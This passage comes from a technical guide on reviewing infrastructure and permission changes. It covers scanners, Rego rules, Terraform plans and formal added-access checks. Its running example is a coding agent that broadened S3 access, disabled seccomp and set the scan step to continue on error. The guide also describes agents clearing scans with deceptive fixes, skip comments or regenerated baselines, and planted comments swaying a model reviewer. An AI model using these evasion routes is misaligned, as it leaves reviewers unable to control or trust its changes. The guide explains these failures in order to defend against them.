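For most teams, it is better to require strict review based on which file changed than on who changed it. The security team then reviews every change to the seccomp profile, so nobody needs to prove who wrote a change or has a reason to hide it. The review also covers human mistakes, which account for much of the excess access in existing policies. Agents can still have more limited credentials than people. Moustakis would give them only short-lived, read-only access to live systems, which limits the harm if a reviewer misses something.

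### Which changes can skip the extra approval

Extra approvals can become a formality. AWS warns of "consent fatigue", in which reviewers who have to approve everything begin to approve by reflex. The concern is realistic, since Nx required a code owner's approval for every pull request and still merged the flaw in its workflow.

If a security team had to approve every infrastructure pull request by an undisclosed agent, roughly six in seven would contain no new access to decide on, based on the rate Barrak and colleagues estimated. A reviewer who has approved six requests without finding anything is likely to read the seventh less carefully.

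A change can safely skip the security approver if it isn't a weakening change, that is, if P(new) is a subset of P(old). Corrected comments, reformatted policies and removed permissions all meet this condition. Removing a permission may break the service, but functional tests should catch that. A tool has to confirm the condition, because the author's description isn't reliable and a deletion can loosen a setting. If the tool can't confirm it, a person reviews the change.

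Other exemptions need more care. Bots that update version numbers almost never broaden permissions, but a new version can introduce malicious code without changing permissions, as happened with `tj-actions/changed-files`. Those updates can skip the access review only if something else checks the new version. Changes to a test environment can skip it if that environment has its own cloud account and no credentials that work in production. Moving a file or removing a server may not need an access review, but someone should still check whether it will destroy data.

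Edits to trust policies, to permissions that let an identity change other permissions, to the pipeline's own checks and to the ownership file should always go to a person, because a mistake there can disable the other protections. Without routine changes to review, the reviewer of the thumbnail pull request can spend time on a specific question, such as whether the service should be able to delete objects in every bucket. A team can check whether its approvals have become a formality by counting how often the security reviewer asks for a narrower setting. If several months pass without such a request, the edits may be unusually good, or they may not be getting a close review.

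## How policy-as-code scanners work and what they miss

Policy as code means writing security rules as programs that a tool runs against configuration files. Scanners such as Checkov, Trivy and KICS come with hundreds of these rules. The thumbnail pipeline had a scan step because no security team can read every line of every pull request. If the agent had not edited the pipeline file, a scanner would very likely have failed the run over `Unconfined` and `s3:*`. Other edits with much the same effect can pass, usually because a rule tests a single value in a single file.

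### From a file to an exit code

A scanner first parses the file into nested data, where a program can look up any setting by its path. It then selects the rules for that type of file and runs each one. A rule looks up one or more values, compares them with what it allows, and passes or fails. The scanner lists the failures, usually with a rule ID and the name of the resource, and returns an exit code, which is zero for success. The pipeline uses only that code to decide whether the step passed.

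*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) automates these steps with Checkov. The program runs the scanner on a file, gets the results as JSON and extracts the IDs of the failed rules. One such rule, `CKV_AWS_8`, requires encryption on the disks of new servers, and a file that never mentions encryption fails it.

A scan can also pass without checking anything. If the parser can't read a file, no rule runs on it, and the report may show no findings. Trivy exits with code zero by default even when it reports problems, so a pipeline that should stop on them has to set a nonzero exit code. A team can test for both faults by scanning a file with a known violation and confirming that the run fails.

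### A Rego rule for the seccomp setting

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. Conftest, a command-line tool built on it, runs Rego rules on configuration files. This rule rejects a container whose seccomp profile is `Unconfined`:

```rego
package main

deny contains msg if {
  some c in input.spec.template.spec.containers
  c.securityContext.seccompProfile.type == "Unconfined"
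  msg := sprintf("%s has no seccomp filter", [c.name])
}
```

`input` is the parsed manifest. Rego looks for a container `c` that satisfies every line between the braces, and adds a message to `deny` for each one it finds. These are the relevant lines of the agent's manifest:

```yaml
spec:
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
        - name: thumbnails
          securityContext:
            seccompProfile:
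              type: Unconfined
```

The only possible value of `c` is the `thumbnails` container. Its profile type is `Unconfined`, so the comparison holds and the last line builds the message "thumbnails has no seccomp filter". Conftest prints the message and returns a non-zero exit code, which fails the step.

If the agent instead deletes the `seccompProfile` lines, the path in the comparison no longer leads to a value. Rego treats the expression as undefined, so the condition fails without raising an error. `deny` stays empty and the manifest passes, although on many clusters the container will run without a seccomp filter.

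The rule therefore has to test for absence too. It also has to allow for inheritance, because a container without its own profile uses the Pod's. The revised rule works out which profile applies and accepts only two values:

```rego
package main

pod := input.spec.template.spec
path := ["securityContext", "seccompProfile", "type"]

deny contains msg if {
  some c in pod.containers
  profile := object.get(c, path, object.get(pod, path, "none"))
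  not profile in {"RuntimeDefault", "Localhost"}
  msg := sprintf("%s: seccomp profile is %s", [c.name, profile])
}
```

`object.get` looks up a path and returns its last argument if the path is missing. Here it checks the container, then the Pod, and returns "none" if neither has a value.

| Manifest | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Container set to `Unconfined` | rejects | rejects |
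| No profile on the container or the Pod | accepts | rejects |
| Pod set to `Unconfined`, container silent | accepts | rejects |
| Pod set to `RuntimeDefault`, container silent | accepts | accepts |
| Container set to `RuntimeDefault` with `privileged: true` | accepts | accepts |

The last row is still wrong because Kubernetes runs privileged containers without a filter. The team needs another rule for privileged mode. The revised rule also ignores init containers, which run before the main ones and have their own list in the manifest. It works only for manifests with the same layout as this one. In a CronJob, which Kubernetes runs on a schedule, the containers are at a deeper path, so `pod` is undefined and every CronJob passes.

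Each row of the table can become a test of the rule, made up of a small manifest and the expected result. Those tests would fail if someone later simplified the rule and lost the check for absence.

### Ready-made rules and a team's own

Ready-made rules save a team from having to anticipate each mistake, but their coverage varies. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) ran ten scanners on a set of faulty manifests. The table shows three of them. "Access roles" are Kubernetes's own permissions, which set who may do what in a cluster.

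| Scanner | Built-in Kubernetes rules | Faults found, of 79 | Pod security, of 33 | Access roles, of 26 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 43 | 22 | 12 | 0.705 |
| Trivy | 169 | 42 | 25 | 10 | 0.694 |
| Checkov | 113 | 30 | 18 | 5 | 0.550 |

F1 combines precision, the share of a tool's warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of real problems it finds. With precision P and recall R, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a tool scores well only if both are high.

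KICS and Trivy scored best, but each missed nearly half of the faults. None of the ten scanners flagged a missing Pod Security label on a namespace, which is a named section of a cluster. That label sets which level of the Pod Security Standards Kubernetes enforces there, so deleting it can switch off a protection for every workload in the namespace.

Scanners for pipeline files also differ, according to *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026). In one comparison, poutine had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.11, so it missed about nine in ten weaknesses. zizmor had a higher recall of 0.59, but its precision was 0.23, meaning about three in four of its warnings were wrong. Scanners did better on the narrower task of finding third-party steps not fixed to an exact version, where frizbee had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.73.

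General rule sets also catch a problem only if somebody has written a rule for it. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026), a paper on detecting Kubernetes mistakes with language models, describes existing tools as limited by how complete and up to date their rules are.

A ready-made rule can't include what only the company knows. If the agent had allowed the thumbnail service to read `billing-archive/*`, the statement would have named one action and one bucket, so a general rule against wildcards would not have rejected it. The company could write its own rule requiring every storage permission in this repository to be for a folder in the `thumbs` bucket. That rule would accept `thumbs/profiles/*` and reject both `billing-archive/*` and `*`.

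Rules that a team writes itself need an owner to update them when the service changes. They can also fail silently. By default, Conftest evaluates only rules in the package `main`, so it skips rules in other packages unless someone specifies those packages. Most teams should use a ready-made set for common mistakes and write a few rules for their most important limits. The two kinds can share a language, since KICS and Trivy use Rego, as Conftest does. Checkov's rules are in Python and YAML.

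### What a pass rate counts

Two scanners can give very different results on the same files. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, 124 of 134 files from Claude Opus 4 under the most detailed prompt passed Trivy (92.5%), but only 31 passed Checkov (23.1%). The model may have been a later one than its label suggests, because the study's conference version gives its technical name as `claude-opus-4-5`.

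Most of the gap comes from how a pass was defined for each scanner. A file passed Checkov only if it broke none of Checkov's AWS rules, however minor. It passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above. All 31 files that passed Checkov also passed Trivy, another 93 passed only Trivy, and 10 failed both.

The rules that files broke most often explain why Checkov was so much stricter. Across all seven models, these rules required event notifications for storage buckets (583 failures), a copy of each bucket in another region (534) and traffic logs for networks (229). Breaking them doesn't give anyone access, so the 23.1% doesn't mean that three quarters of the files were open to attackers. The 92.5% doesn't mean that nearly all the files were safe to deploy, either.

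The percentages also leave out files that Terraform's validation rejected. Of the 510 files Claude Opus 4 wrote over the whole study, 100 failed validation. Some of the harder requests contributed few files or none, which could make a model look better than it would on the full set.

Vargas and colleagues recommend using several scanners, but their results give little support for this. Every file that failed Trivy in this comparison also failed Checkov, so running both would have rejected the same files as Checkov alone. The Kubernetes comparison is better evidence for a second scanner, because KICS found more faults in access roles and Trivy found more in Pod settings. But the totals don't show how many of those faults the other tool missed.

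### Terraform source and the computed plan

Terraform source often leaves out the values a rule needs. If the thumbnail policy is part of a module, a reusable group of Terraform files, its action might be written as `var.storage_actions`, with the production value set in a separate file or supplied by the pipeline at deployment. Scanners can fill in default values and follow some modules, but they can't apply a rule against `s3:*` to a value they don't have.

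Terraform produces a plan by resolving the variables and modules and comparing the result with the existing infrastructure. It can export the plan as JSON for a scanner or a Rego rule to read. If a variable is set to `s3:*` in production, the plan normally contains `s3:*`.

Some values remain unknown until deployment, however, because AWS assigns certain identifiers only when it creates a resource. If a policy refers to a bucket that the same plan will create, Terraform may not know the bucket's ARN yet. Because Terraform treats the policy as a single piece of text, it marks the entire policy as unknown, including any `s3:*` in it. A scan of the source would find the wildcard, but a rule that searches the plan finds nothing and passes, for the same reason that the original seccomp rule passed a manifest without the field.

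It therefore makes sense to scan the source when someone opens a pull request and the plan before deployment. A plan rule should also fail, or require human review, when the policy it checks is unknown.

Producing a plan takes more work than scanning source code. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, 413 of 2,132 valid files could not produce a plan, and 346 of those lacked a value for a required variable. A real repository usually contains those values, but the pipeline has to supply the right ones. Planning also requires cloud credentials and runs Terraform's plugins, so planning an unapproved pull request can expose the credentials, which should at least be read-only.

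Source scans have the opposite problem. They fail files when they can't resolve references. Vargas and colleagues say GPT-5.4 had worse Trivy results under the most detailed prompt because the prompt led it to add encrypted logs that depended on other resources, and Trivy couldn't resolve the connections.

### Dangers spread across several files

The revised Rego rule accepts `Localhost` without opening the custom profile that the manifest names, so an agent can change the profile's default action to `SCMP_ACT_ALLOW` and the manifest still passes. The profile is JSON, so the team can write a separate rule for it that rejects any default action other than an error or a kill. That rule would still miss a call added to the profile's allowed calls, such as `io_uring_setup`, unless the team listed the calls it wanted to forbid.

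Helm templates cause a similar problem in Kubernetes. Many teams generate manifests from them and keep each environment's settings in a separate values file. A scan that uses the default values can pass while the production values turn on privileged mode, so the scanner has to read the manifest that Helm generates for production.

Other edits are dangerous only in combination. Deleting the Dockerfile's `USER` line makes the `SYS_ADMIN` capability in the thumbnail manifest effective, but a Dockerfile rule and a manifest rule may each give a moderate warning without reporting that one change enables the other. In IAM, the Lambda route to administrator permissions requires both the right to create and run functions and the right to pass an administrator role. If those rights are in separate policies, a rule that checks one policy at a time will never find both together.

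Some scanners have rules that follow connections between resources. Checkov, for example, can check whether a bucket has a separate resource that blocks public access. Someone still has to write a rule for each dangerous combination, and the scanner needs all the relevant files at once. If a Lambda policy is in another team's repository, the scanner can't connect it to the resources in this one.

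Even within a single policy, a rule may catch only one form of a problem. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of Terraform repairs by language models, warns that a check may report a wildcard resource in one position and miss the same wildcard in an adjacent one.

### Repairs that satisfy the scanner

That gap matters more when an agent receives the scanner's findings and edits the file until they disappear. *TerraProbe* uses the term "deceptive fix" for a repair that satisfies Checkov without achieving the rule's purpose. An agent can produce one without intending to, for example by rewriting a wildcard in a form the rule doesn't recognise. The scan then passes, as it would after a proper repair.

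Rerunning the scanner catches simpler mistakes. In one of Chauhan's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a file with unencrypted disks. It switched off the server's public address instead, which looks like a security improvement in a diff. Checkov still reported the unencrypted disks (`CKV_AWS_8`), and the model added encryption on its second attempt.

Chauhan tested how well three models could repair 70 small files from Checkov's test suite, each of which broke a different rule. A repair counted only if the file parsed, the original finding disappeared and no new rule failed. Depending on the model and prompt, 32% to 50% of single attempts succeeded. When the models saw the results of each failed attempt and could try up to two more times, the success rate was 68% to 92%.

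Those figures measure success according to Checkov, which also supplied the feedback. The check for new failures compares only rule IDs, so if a file already has one unencrypted bucket, a repair that adds another doesn't count as a new failure.

Vargas and colleagues also gave models their scanner findings and one chance to revise. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 17.7% to 61.4% on Trivy, but only from 0.5% to 2.8% on Checkov. The number of files fell from 435 to 355 between the two rounds. Very few of the missing files can have been excluded because they had already passed both scanners, so many of the rest were probably invalid after revision. If all 80 missing files counted as failures, the second Trivy rate would be about 50%, still a large improvement.

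### Comments, baseline files and long reports

Many scanners let an author switch off a rule for one resource by adding a comment to that resource. In Checkov, the comment `#checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_8:temporary` skips the check for an unencrypted disk and records "temporary" as the reason. Teams need such exceptions, for example for a storage driver that has to run in privileged mode. But an agent trying to clear a failed scan can add the comment too. The scan then passes while the rule still applies to everything else, so the change is harder to notice than the thumbnail agent's `continue-on-error`.

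A scanner's report may not show that a comment suppressed a finding. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a Cisco tool that runs Semgrep on application code. When a dangerous line ends in `# nosemgrep`, the tool reports neither the problem nor the suppression. Semgrep has an option to ignore such comments, so a team can run a second scan with that option on and send any differences to a reviewer. If a scanner has no such option, searching the diff for new suppression comments finds many of the same suppressions.

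A baseline file suppresses findings in bulk. A team that adopts a scanner for an old repository may get hundreds of findings, so it saves them in a file and fails the run only for new ones. If an agent adds `s3:*` and then regenerates the file, the wildcard is saved as a known finding and won't fail the run. The baseline file, the scanner's settings and the list of skipped rules need the same owner as the pipeline.

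Even when nothing is suppressed, a reviewer may skim past a serious finding, such as one about `Unconfined`, if the report also has forty about logs, labels and backups. A team that can't clear those forty may allow merges even when the scan fails, as the thumbnail agent did with a one-line change.

A better arrangement is to block merges on a short list of rules and report everything else separately. For the thumbnail service, the list could include missing or unconfined seccomp profiles, privileged mode, added capabilities, containers that run as root, and wildcards in IAM policies. The other findings can wait for scheduled maintenance. Failures are then rare enough that someone will probably read them.

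### Language models as reviewers

A language model can look for mistakes in a configuration file without a separate rule for each one. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) found in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* that how well GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did this depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers tested the models on 430 GitHub scripts for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that configure servers. They labelled 341 of the scripts as containing a security smell, such as a password in the code, and the other 89 as having none.

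With a general prompt to analyse the code as a security expert, GPT-4o found 42% of the smells and Gemini 51%. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 58% to 89%, and Gemini's from 66% to 74%, with a guided prompt to identify the tool, list the smells that can occur in it and check the code and its comments for each one.

Those gains are weak evidence that GPT-4o can detect excess permissions. Roughly nine tenths of its additional detections were secrets in the code or suspicious comments, such as a note to fix something later, and the guided prompt included an explicit question about comments. The category closest to excess access was "admin by default", with only nine cases. In the five Ansible cases, GPT-4o's recall fell from 40% to 20% with the guided prompt. Its precision was 6.7%, which corresponds to one correct warning and fourteen false ones. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, so the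 exact rates are out of date, but a single F1 score can still mask poor performance in the category a team cares about most.

*A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection* (Bin Bari, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, compared four newer models with three scanners on 56 Terraform repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 82 of 86 misconfigurations when its prompt included similar labelled examples. The scanner tfsec, whose makers have since merged it into Trivy, found 79, and Checkov found 75.

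The evidence in Bin Bari's thesis is too weak to support its conclusion that language models could replace rule-based scanners. In one table, tfsec has a slightly higher detection rate than Sonnet, at 94.2% to 92.9%. Sonnet also raised more false alarms, with about 41% of its warnings correct, compared with 49% of tfsec's. The comparison probably favours tfsec, because the dataset's labels began as tfsec output that people then checked. Some of the models' "false alarms" may be real problems that the labels left out.

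By category, Sonnet found more cases where the danger depended on context, such as test settings in a production environment. Tfsec found more cases of publicly exposed storage and overly broad IAM policies, the two categories closest to the thumbnail agent's storage edit. A rule can match a wildcard every time because its form is fixed, but judging whether a setting belongs in production requires checking names and other files.

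A model can also report different findings for an unchanged file. Models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different findings, as Firouzi and colleagues acknowledge. The findings also depend on the wording of the prompt and the examples included with it. In Bin Bari's test, GPT-5.1 found 44 of the 86 misconfigurations without labelled examples and 74 with them, but its false alarms also rose sharply. If a finding disappears after an edit, the edit may have fixed the problem or the model may have given a different answer. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same file until someone changes the rule or upgrades the scanner.

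One way to combine the two is to run the rules first and then use a model to remove false alarms. *IntelliSA* (2026) does this with a filter that learns from a large language model. It reached F1 scores of 85% on Puppet, 88% on Ansible and 77% on Chef, a similar tool, and outperformed the rule-based tools and language models it was compared with. But a filter can also remove a correct warning, so a team shouldn't let it dismiss findings from the short list that blocks merges.

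For the thumbnail service, a model would be most useful for judging whether the feature needs the permission, which no general rule can do. It could read the endpoint's code, find only a single upload, and flag the policy's delete permission. Neither Firouzi and colleagues nor Bin Bari tested this, because they gave the models configuration without the application code. Until someone does, a model's review is best treated as a comment for the human reviewer, with fixed rules deciding whether the pipeline passes. The model also reads text that the pull request's author controls, so a planted comment could lead it to approve a change that a rule would reject.

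## Comparing old and new configuration for added access

An added-access check compares two versions of a file and reports anything the new one permits that the old one did not. Unlike a scanner, which tests one version against rules written in advance, it doesn't require anyone to anticipate the particular mistake. For example, it would catch an added permission to read `billing-archive/*` because the old policy allowed nothing outside `thumbs/images/`.

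P(c) is again the set of actions that a configuration c permits. The check computes P(new) \ P(old), the set of actions that only the new version permits. If this set is not empty, the edit is a weakening change. Computing P(old) \ P(new) as well separates edits into four cases, depending on which of the two sets are empty.

| P(new) \ P(old) | P(old) \ P(new) | New version is | Weakening change |
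|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | equivalent | no |
| empty | not empty | stricter | no |
| not empty | empty | looser | yes |
| not empty | not empty | incomparable | yes |

The narrower manifest for the thumbnail profiler falls in the bottom row. It drops all capabilities and then adds `PERFMON`. The old manifest kept the runtime's default set, which in Docker has fourteen capabilities, including `CHOWN` (changing the owner of any file) and `NET_RAW` (sending hand-made network packets). The container therefore loses fourteen capabilities and gains one. This is probably an improvement overall, but the check should flag the addition instead of comparing totals, because removing the other capabilities doesn't limit what a process can do with `PERFMON`. Somebody has to confirm, for instance, that the service runs as a non-root user, since a root process with that capability could measure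 other programs on the node.

### Capabilities and system calls

To compare capabilities, a program fills in the defaults in both configurations, then lists the capabilities that appear only in the new one. The agent's manifest gives the container the runtime's usual set plus `SYS_ADMIN`, so the program lists only `SYS_ADMIN`. If the new manifest has no seccomp field, the program also has to fill in what the cluster would apply, which is often no filter. Otherwise the comparison would treat a removed protection as a removed permission.

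A seccomp profile without argument conditions is also easy to compare, because the sets contain only the names of calls. Adding `io_uring_setup` to the five-call profile gives a difference of one name. Deleting the condition from the profile's `socket` rule adds no name, so to detect that edit the sets have to contain calls together with their arguments:

- the old set contains `socket(d, t, p)` for every *d* except 38
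- the new set contains `socket(d, t, p)` for every *d*
- the difference is `socket(38, t, p)`, for every *t* and *p*

The set of system calls and arguments that a seccomp filter permits fully describes its behaviour because, as *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) explains, the filter's result depends only on the call's number and arguments, not on what the process did earlier. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest result. The permitted set is then the intersection of the filters' sets, so adding a filter can't widen access.

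The set should also include the processor architecture. *Zero-consistency root emulation for unprivileged container image build* (2024) points out that a seccomp filter receives a system call's number, not its name, and that the numbers vary between architectures. A profile can list the architectures it covers, so an edit that adds a 32-bit architecture may permit more calls without adding any call names.

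The other edits in the thumbnail pull request fit the same scheme, although the sets contain different things.

| Edit | Members of the set | Added access |
|---|---|---|
| `SYS_ADMIN` in the manifest | capabilities | `SYS_ADMIN` |
| `RuntimeDefault` to `Unconfined` | system calls with arguments | every call the default profile refuses |
| Deleted `USER` line | user IDs the program runs as | 0, if the base image's user is root |
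| `s3:*` on every resource | requests to AWS | every S3 request except reads and writes in `thumbs/images/` |
| `continue-on-error` on the scan step | changes people can merge | changes that fail the scan |

### Turning IAM policies into formulas

Nobody can list every request that an IAM policy allows, because an object's name can be almost any string. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that avoids this problem by turning each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

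The formula has a variable for the principal (*p*), one for the action (*a*) and one for the resource (*r*), plus variables for details of the request such as the caller's network address. Each statement becomes a test on these variables, and the policy's formula requires a matching Allow and no matching Deny:

(Allow₁ ∨ Allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(Deny₁ ∨ Deny₂ ∨ …)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

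To compare two versions, Zelkova passes their formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. The solver handles strings and numbers, so it can work with wildcards and address ranges. The formula for added access is New ∧ ¬Old. Any solution is a concrete request that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the edit adds no access, which test requests could not prove however many were run.

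An example from Backes and colleagues shows why it helps to compare what policies allow instead of comparing their text. One policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Another lets everybody read the whole course folder but denies students the answers. The second policy allows everything the first one did, and it also lets anyone read other files in the folder, such as the class roster, even though its Deny statement makes it look careful.

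Conditions can mislead a reviewer in the same way. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue that accepts messages only from a source called `mytopic`. If an edit adds the prefix `ForAllValues:` to the condition's operator, the condition also holds when a request names no source. Anyone can then send messages to the queue by leaving the source out, although the edited condition looks at least as strict as the original.

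### The thumbnail policy by hand

The thumbnail policy belongs to the service's role, so the principal is fixed, and neither version has conditions. Without the `arn:aws:s3:::` at the start of each resource, the two formulas are:

- Old: (*a* = `s3:GetObject` ∨ *a* = `s3:PutObject`) ∧ *r* starts with `thumbs/images/`
- New: *a* starts with `s3:`

The new formula doesn't mention *r* because the resource `*` matches everything.

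Nothing satisfies Old ∧ ¬New, because both of the old actions start with `s3:`. The edit therefore takes no access away. For the added access, Old has to be false. It is false if the action is neither `s3:GetObject` nor `s3:PutObject`, or if the resource is outside `thumbs/images/`. Trying some requests gives:

| Request | Old | New | New ∧ ¬Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s3:GetObject` on `thumbs/images/cat.jpg` | true | true | false |
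| `s3:DeleteObject` on `thumbs/images/cat.jpg` | false | true | true |
| `s3:DeleteObject` on `billing-archive/2025.csv` | false | true | true |

The bottom row is a delete request on a bucket unrelated to thumbnails. The old policy denied it and the new one allows it.

For the narrow fix, the new formula is Old ∨ (*a* = `s3:PutObject` ∧ *r* starts with `thumbs/profiles/`). Every solution to New ∧ ¬Old is now an upload to that folder, so the delete request is not among them. Both versions are weakening changes, so a pass/fail check would give both the same result, and the reviewer needs to see which requests each version newly allows.

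### How fast the solvers are

These comparisons are usually fast because most real policies are simple. Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on a million randomly chosen policy questions, and 99% took at most 160 milliseconds. In theory, comparisons can still be extremely slow, because wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. Two of them, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. Zelkova's developers wrote an extension for such patterns, but it was the fastest solver in only 525 of a million checks that had a solution. If every solver times out, or a policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, the answer is "unknown". A team should treat "unknown" as if the tool had found new access.

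### AWS's custom policy checks

AWS customers can use Zelkova through IAM Access Analyzer, a service for examining permissions. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes three kinds of custom check. The first compares a policy with a reference policy, such as its previous version. The second tests whether a policy allows any of a list of actions or gives access to any of a list of resources. The third tests whether a policy could make a resource public.

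AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* describes a check in which a program submits the existing and new policies as JSON and specifies whether they are identity or resource policies. Resource policies include bucket policies and role trust policies, so the check covers edits that let a new principal assume a role. It returns `PASS` if the new policy allows no new access and `FAIL` if it might.

In the worked example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets users start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name. The new policy allows the same two actions without that condition, so the check fails, although a text comparison would show only deleted lines. The article also describes a pipeline that runs the checks on each pull request and posts any failure as a comment on the request.

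AWS charges about £2 per 1,000 of these checks in its European Sovereign Cloud, so a team that compared ten policies in each of 100 pull requests a month would pay about £2 a month. Basic validation of a policy's grammar and style is free.

The documentation also sets out several limits:

- The check considers only the policies it receives. It can't tell whether an account belongs to a particular organisation, so it can't compare the values of `aws:PrincipalOrgId` or `aws:PrincipalAccount`. Trust policies often use these conditions to keep outsiders away from a role, so a person should read any edit to them.
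- In rare cases the tool can't determine whether a statement grants new access. It then fails the check, preferring a false alarm to a missed permission.
- A failed check identifies one statement, even if several grant new access. AWS recommends fixing that statement and running the check again until it passes.

That last recommendation doesn't work if the new access is intentional. Suppose the thumbnail policy gains the line for `thumbs/profiles/*` and a broader statement further down. The check might report only the harmless line, and a reviewer who approved it could miss the broader statement. To avoid this, the team can add the approved line to the old policy and compare the new policy against that version. If this second check passes, the new policy adds no other access.

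The input also has to be the finished policy, which for Terraform usually means the one in the computed plan.

### Describing the difference to a reviewer

A solver finds an example of new access, but AWS's check returns only a description and the position of the statement. The paper by Backes and colleagues described returning a sample request as future work. Even a sample can mislead, because one upload to `thumbs/profiles/` doesn't show whether the policy allows uploads elsewhere.

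*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes PolicySummarizer, a tool that summarizes all the access a new policy adds. It converts New ∧ ¬Old, the requests that only the new policy allows, into a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states that accepts exactly those requests. From this it derives a regular expression (a text pattern) for the affected resources. The pattern can be unreadable, and in one example it had over 4,000 characters, so a language model rewrites it in a shorter form. To compare the two patterns, the tool counts the strings up to a fixed length that both match and divides by the number that at least one matches. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the reviewer gets the exact pattern instead.

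That long pattern came from a small edit. A musician's bucket policy allows everyone to read every file but also denies everyone that access, so nobody can read anything. The edit changes the Deny statement to cover everything except songs in one folder and lyrics in another. The simplified pattern, `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, shows which files are now public.

In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task, and 88% of participants preferred it to reading the raw JSON. But the pattern covers only resources. For the thumbnail agent's edit, it would report every bucket and object, but not that the new actions include deletion.

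Vatsa and colleagues also ran the comparison on 546 pairs of policies. Each pair was an AWS policy and an altered copy.

| Altered copy, compared with the original | Pairs |
|---|---|
| More permissive | 302 |
| Less permissive | 48 |
| Incomparable | 44 |
| Equivalent | 126 |
| No answer before the time limit | 26 |

The alterations were artificial, so these proportions don't measure how often real edits weaken a policy. Nearly 5% of the pairs timed out, so a team needs a procedure for missing answers. A tool that flagged only strictly looser policies would miss the 44 incomparable ones, each of which allows something the original refused. Summarising a single AWS policy took about 5.8 seconds, which is far longer than Zelkova typically takes to answer but still short compared with most test runs.

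Asking a language model to compare the policies directly is much less reliable. Vatsa and colleagues gave several reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy should allow. The models correctly predicted the outcome for 59% to 68% of the requests, compared with about 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a coding agent's claim that its edit adds no access shouldn't replace the check.

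A tool can also count the extra requests the new policy allows. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach to measure how much more one policy allows than another. The count helps sort a long list of changes, since the agent's `s3:*` would score far higher than the narrow fix. But it is a poor measure of danger, because permission to delete one billing archive adds far fewer requests than permission to read a huge folder of public images.

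### Why a failed check should not reject the change

Because the profiling endpoint needs a new storage permission, any correct version of the feature fails the check. If a failure always blocked the merge, the team would have to abandon the feature or switch off the check. A coding agent told to make every check pass might, for example, save the profiles in the images folder, where the service already has permission to write. That would pass the comparison but mix engineers' files with users' pictures.

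The result is better used to decide who reviews the change. AWS (2025) suggests automatically approving policies that conform to a company's standards and inspecting the others more closely. For the thumbnail company, a failed check would send the difference between the old and new configurations to the security team.

A strict comparison may flag more changes than a team expects. A new role has no old policy, so P(old) is empty and everything in the new policy counts as added access. If a team renames a bucket, the policy gains permissions on the new name and loses them on the old one, although the service still does the same work.

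These alarms are correct by the definition, even when the reviewer has little to decide, unlike false alarms, where a tool reports new access that doesn't exist. AWS calls false alarms rare but gives no rate, and there appears to be no published measurement of either kind on real pull requests. A team can measure both by recording, for each flagged change, whether the access was really new and whether the reviewer asked for a narrower setting.

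### When the old version is already too loose

The comparison can't detect excessive access that the old configuration already allowed. If the thumbnail policy had granted `s3:*` on every resource from the start, the agent could have added a statement permitting deletion of the billing archive, and the check would have passed.

Approved additions accumulate because each one becomes part of the old version for the next comparison. For the same reason, the check should compare a pull request's latest commit with the main branch, not with the previous commit. Otherwise an agent could add `s3:*` in one commit and fix a comment in the next, and the final check would find no added access.

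Comparing each policy with a fixed reference policy deals with both problems. AWS's example reference has one statement that allows everything and another that denies dangerous permissions, such as passing any role in a sensitive group. A policy fails if it allows something the reference denies, whatever its previous version allowed. A series of small edits therefore can't add up to a denied permission, and new roles can be checked too. But a reference loose enough for every service in the company would permit far more than the thumbnail service needs, so a team would normally also compare each policy with its previous version.

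Tightening the starting point requires a different comparison, between what a policy allows and what the program needs. PrivLess, the tool in *Permissions on the Loose*, infers the required permissions from each function's code and adjusts them against the policy the function's developers declared. It groups files in the same directory under a wildcard, so the policy doesn't need a statement for every file and still works when new ones are added. It groups only files requested by the same function, because otherwise one function could gain access to another's files. Replacing a loose policy with a tighter one passes the added-access check, and later comparisons start from the tighter version.

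### Access that depends on several policies

Comparing the old and new versions of a single policy can show that the policy allows more, but not whether AWS will grant a particular request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a bucket called Photo in account 222.

| Photo's bucket policy | Ace's own policy | Result |
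|---|---|---|
| allows account 111 | none | refused |
| none | allows reading Photo | refused |
| allows account 111 | allows reading Photo | allowed |

Suppose a pull request adds the policy that lets Ace read the Photo bucket. A comparison of Ace's policy alone flags the edit whether or not the bucket's owner has agreed to it, so the reviewer can't tell from the result whether Ace can now read the photos.

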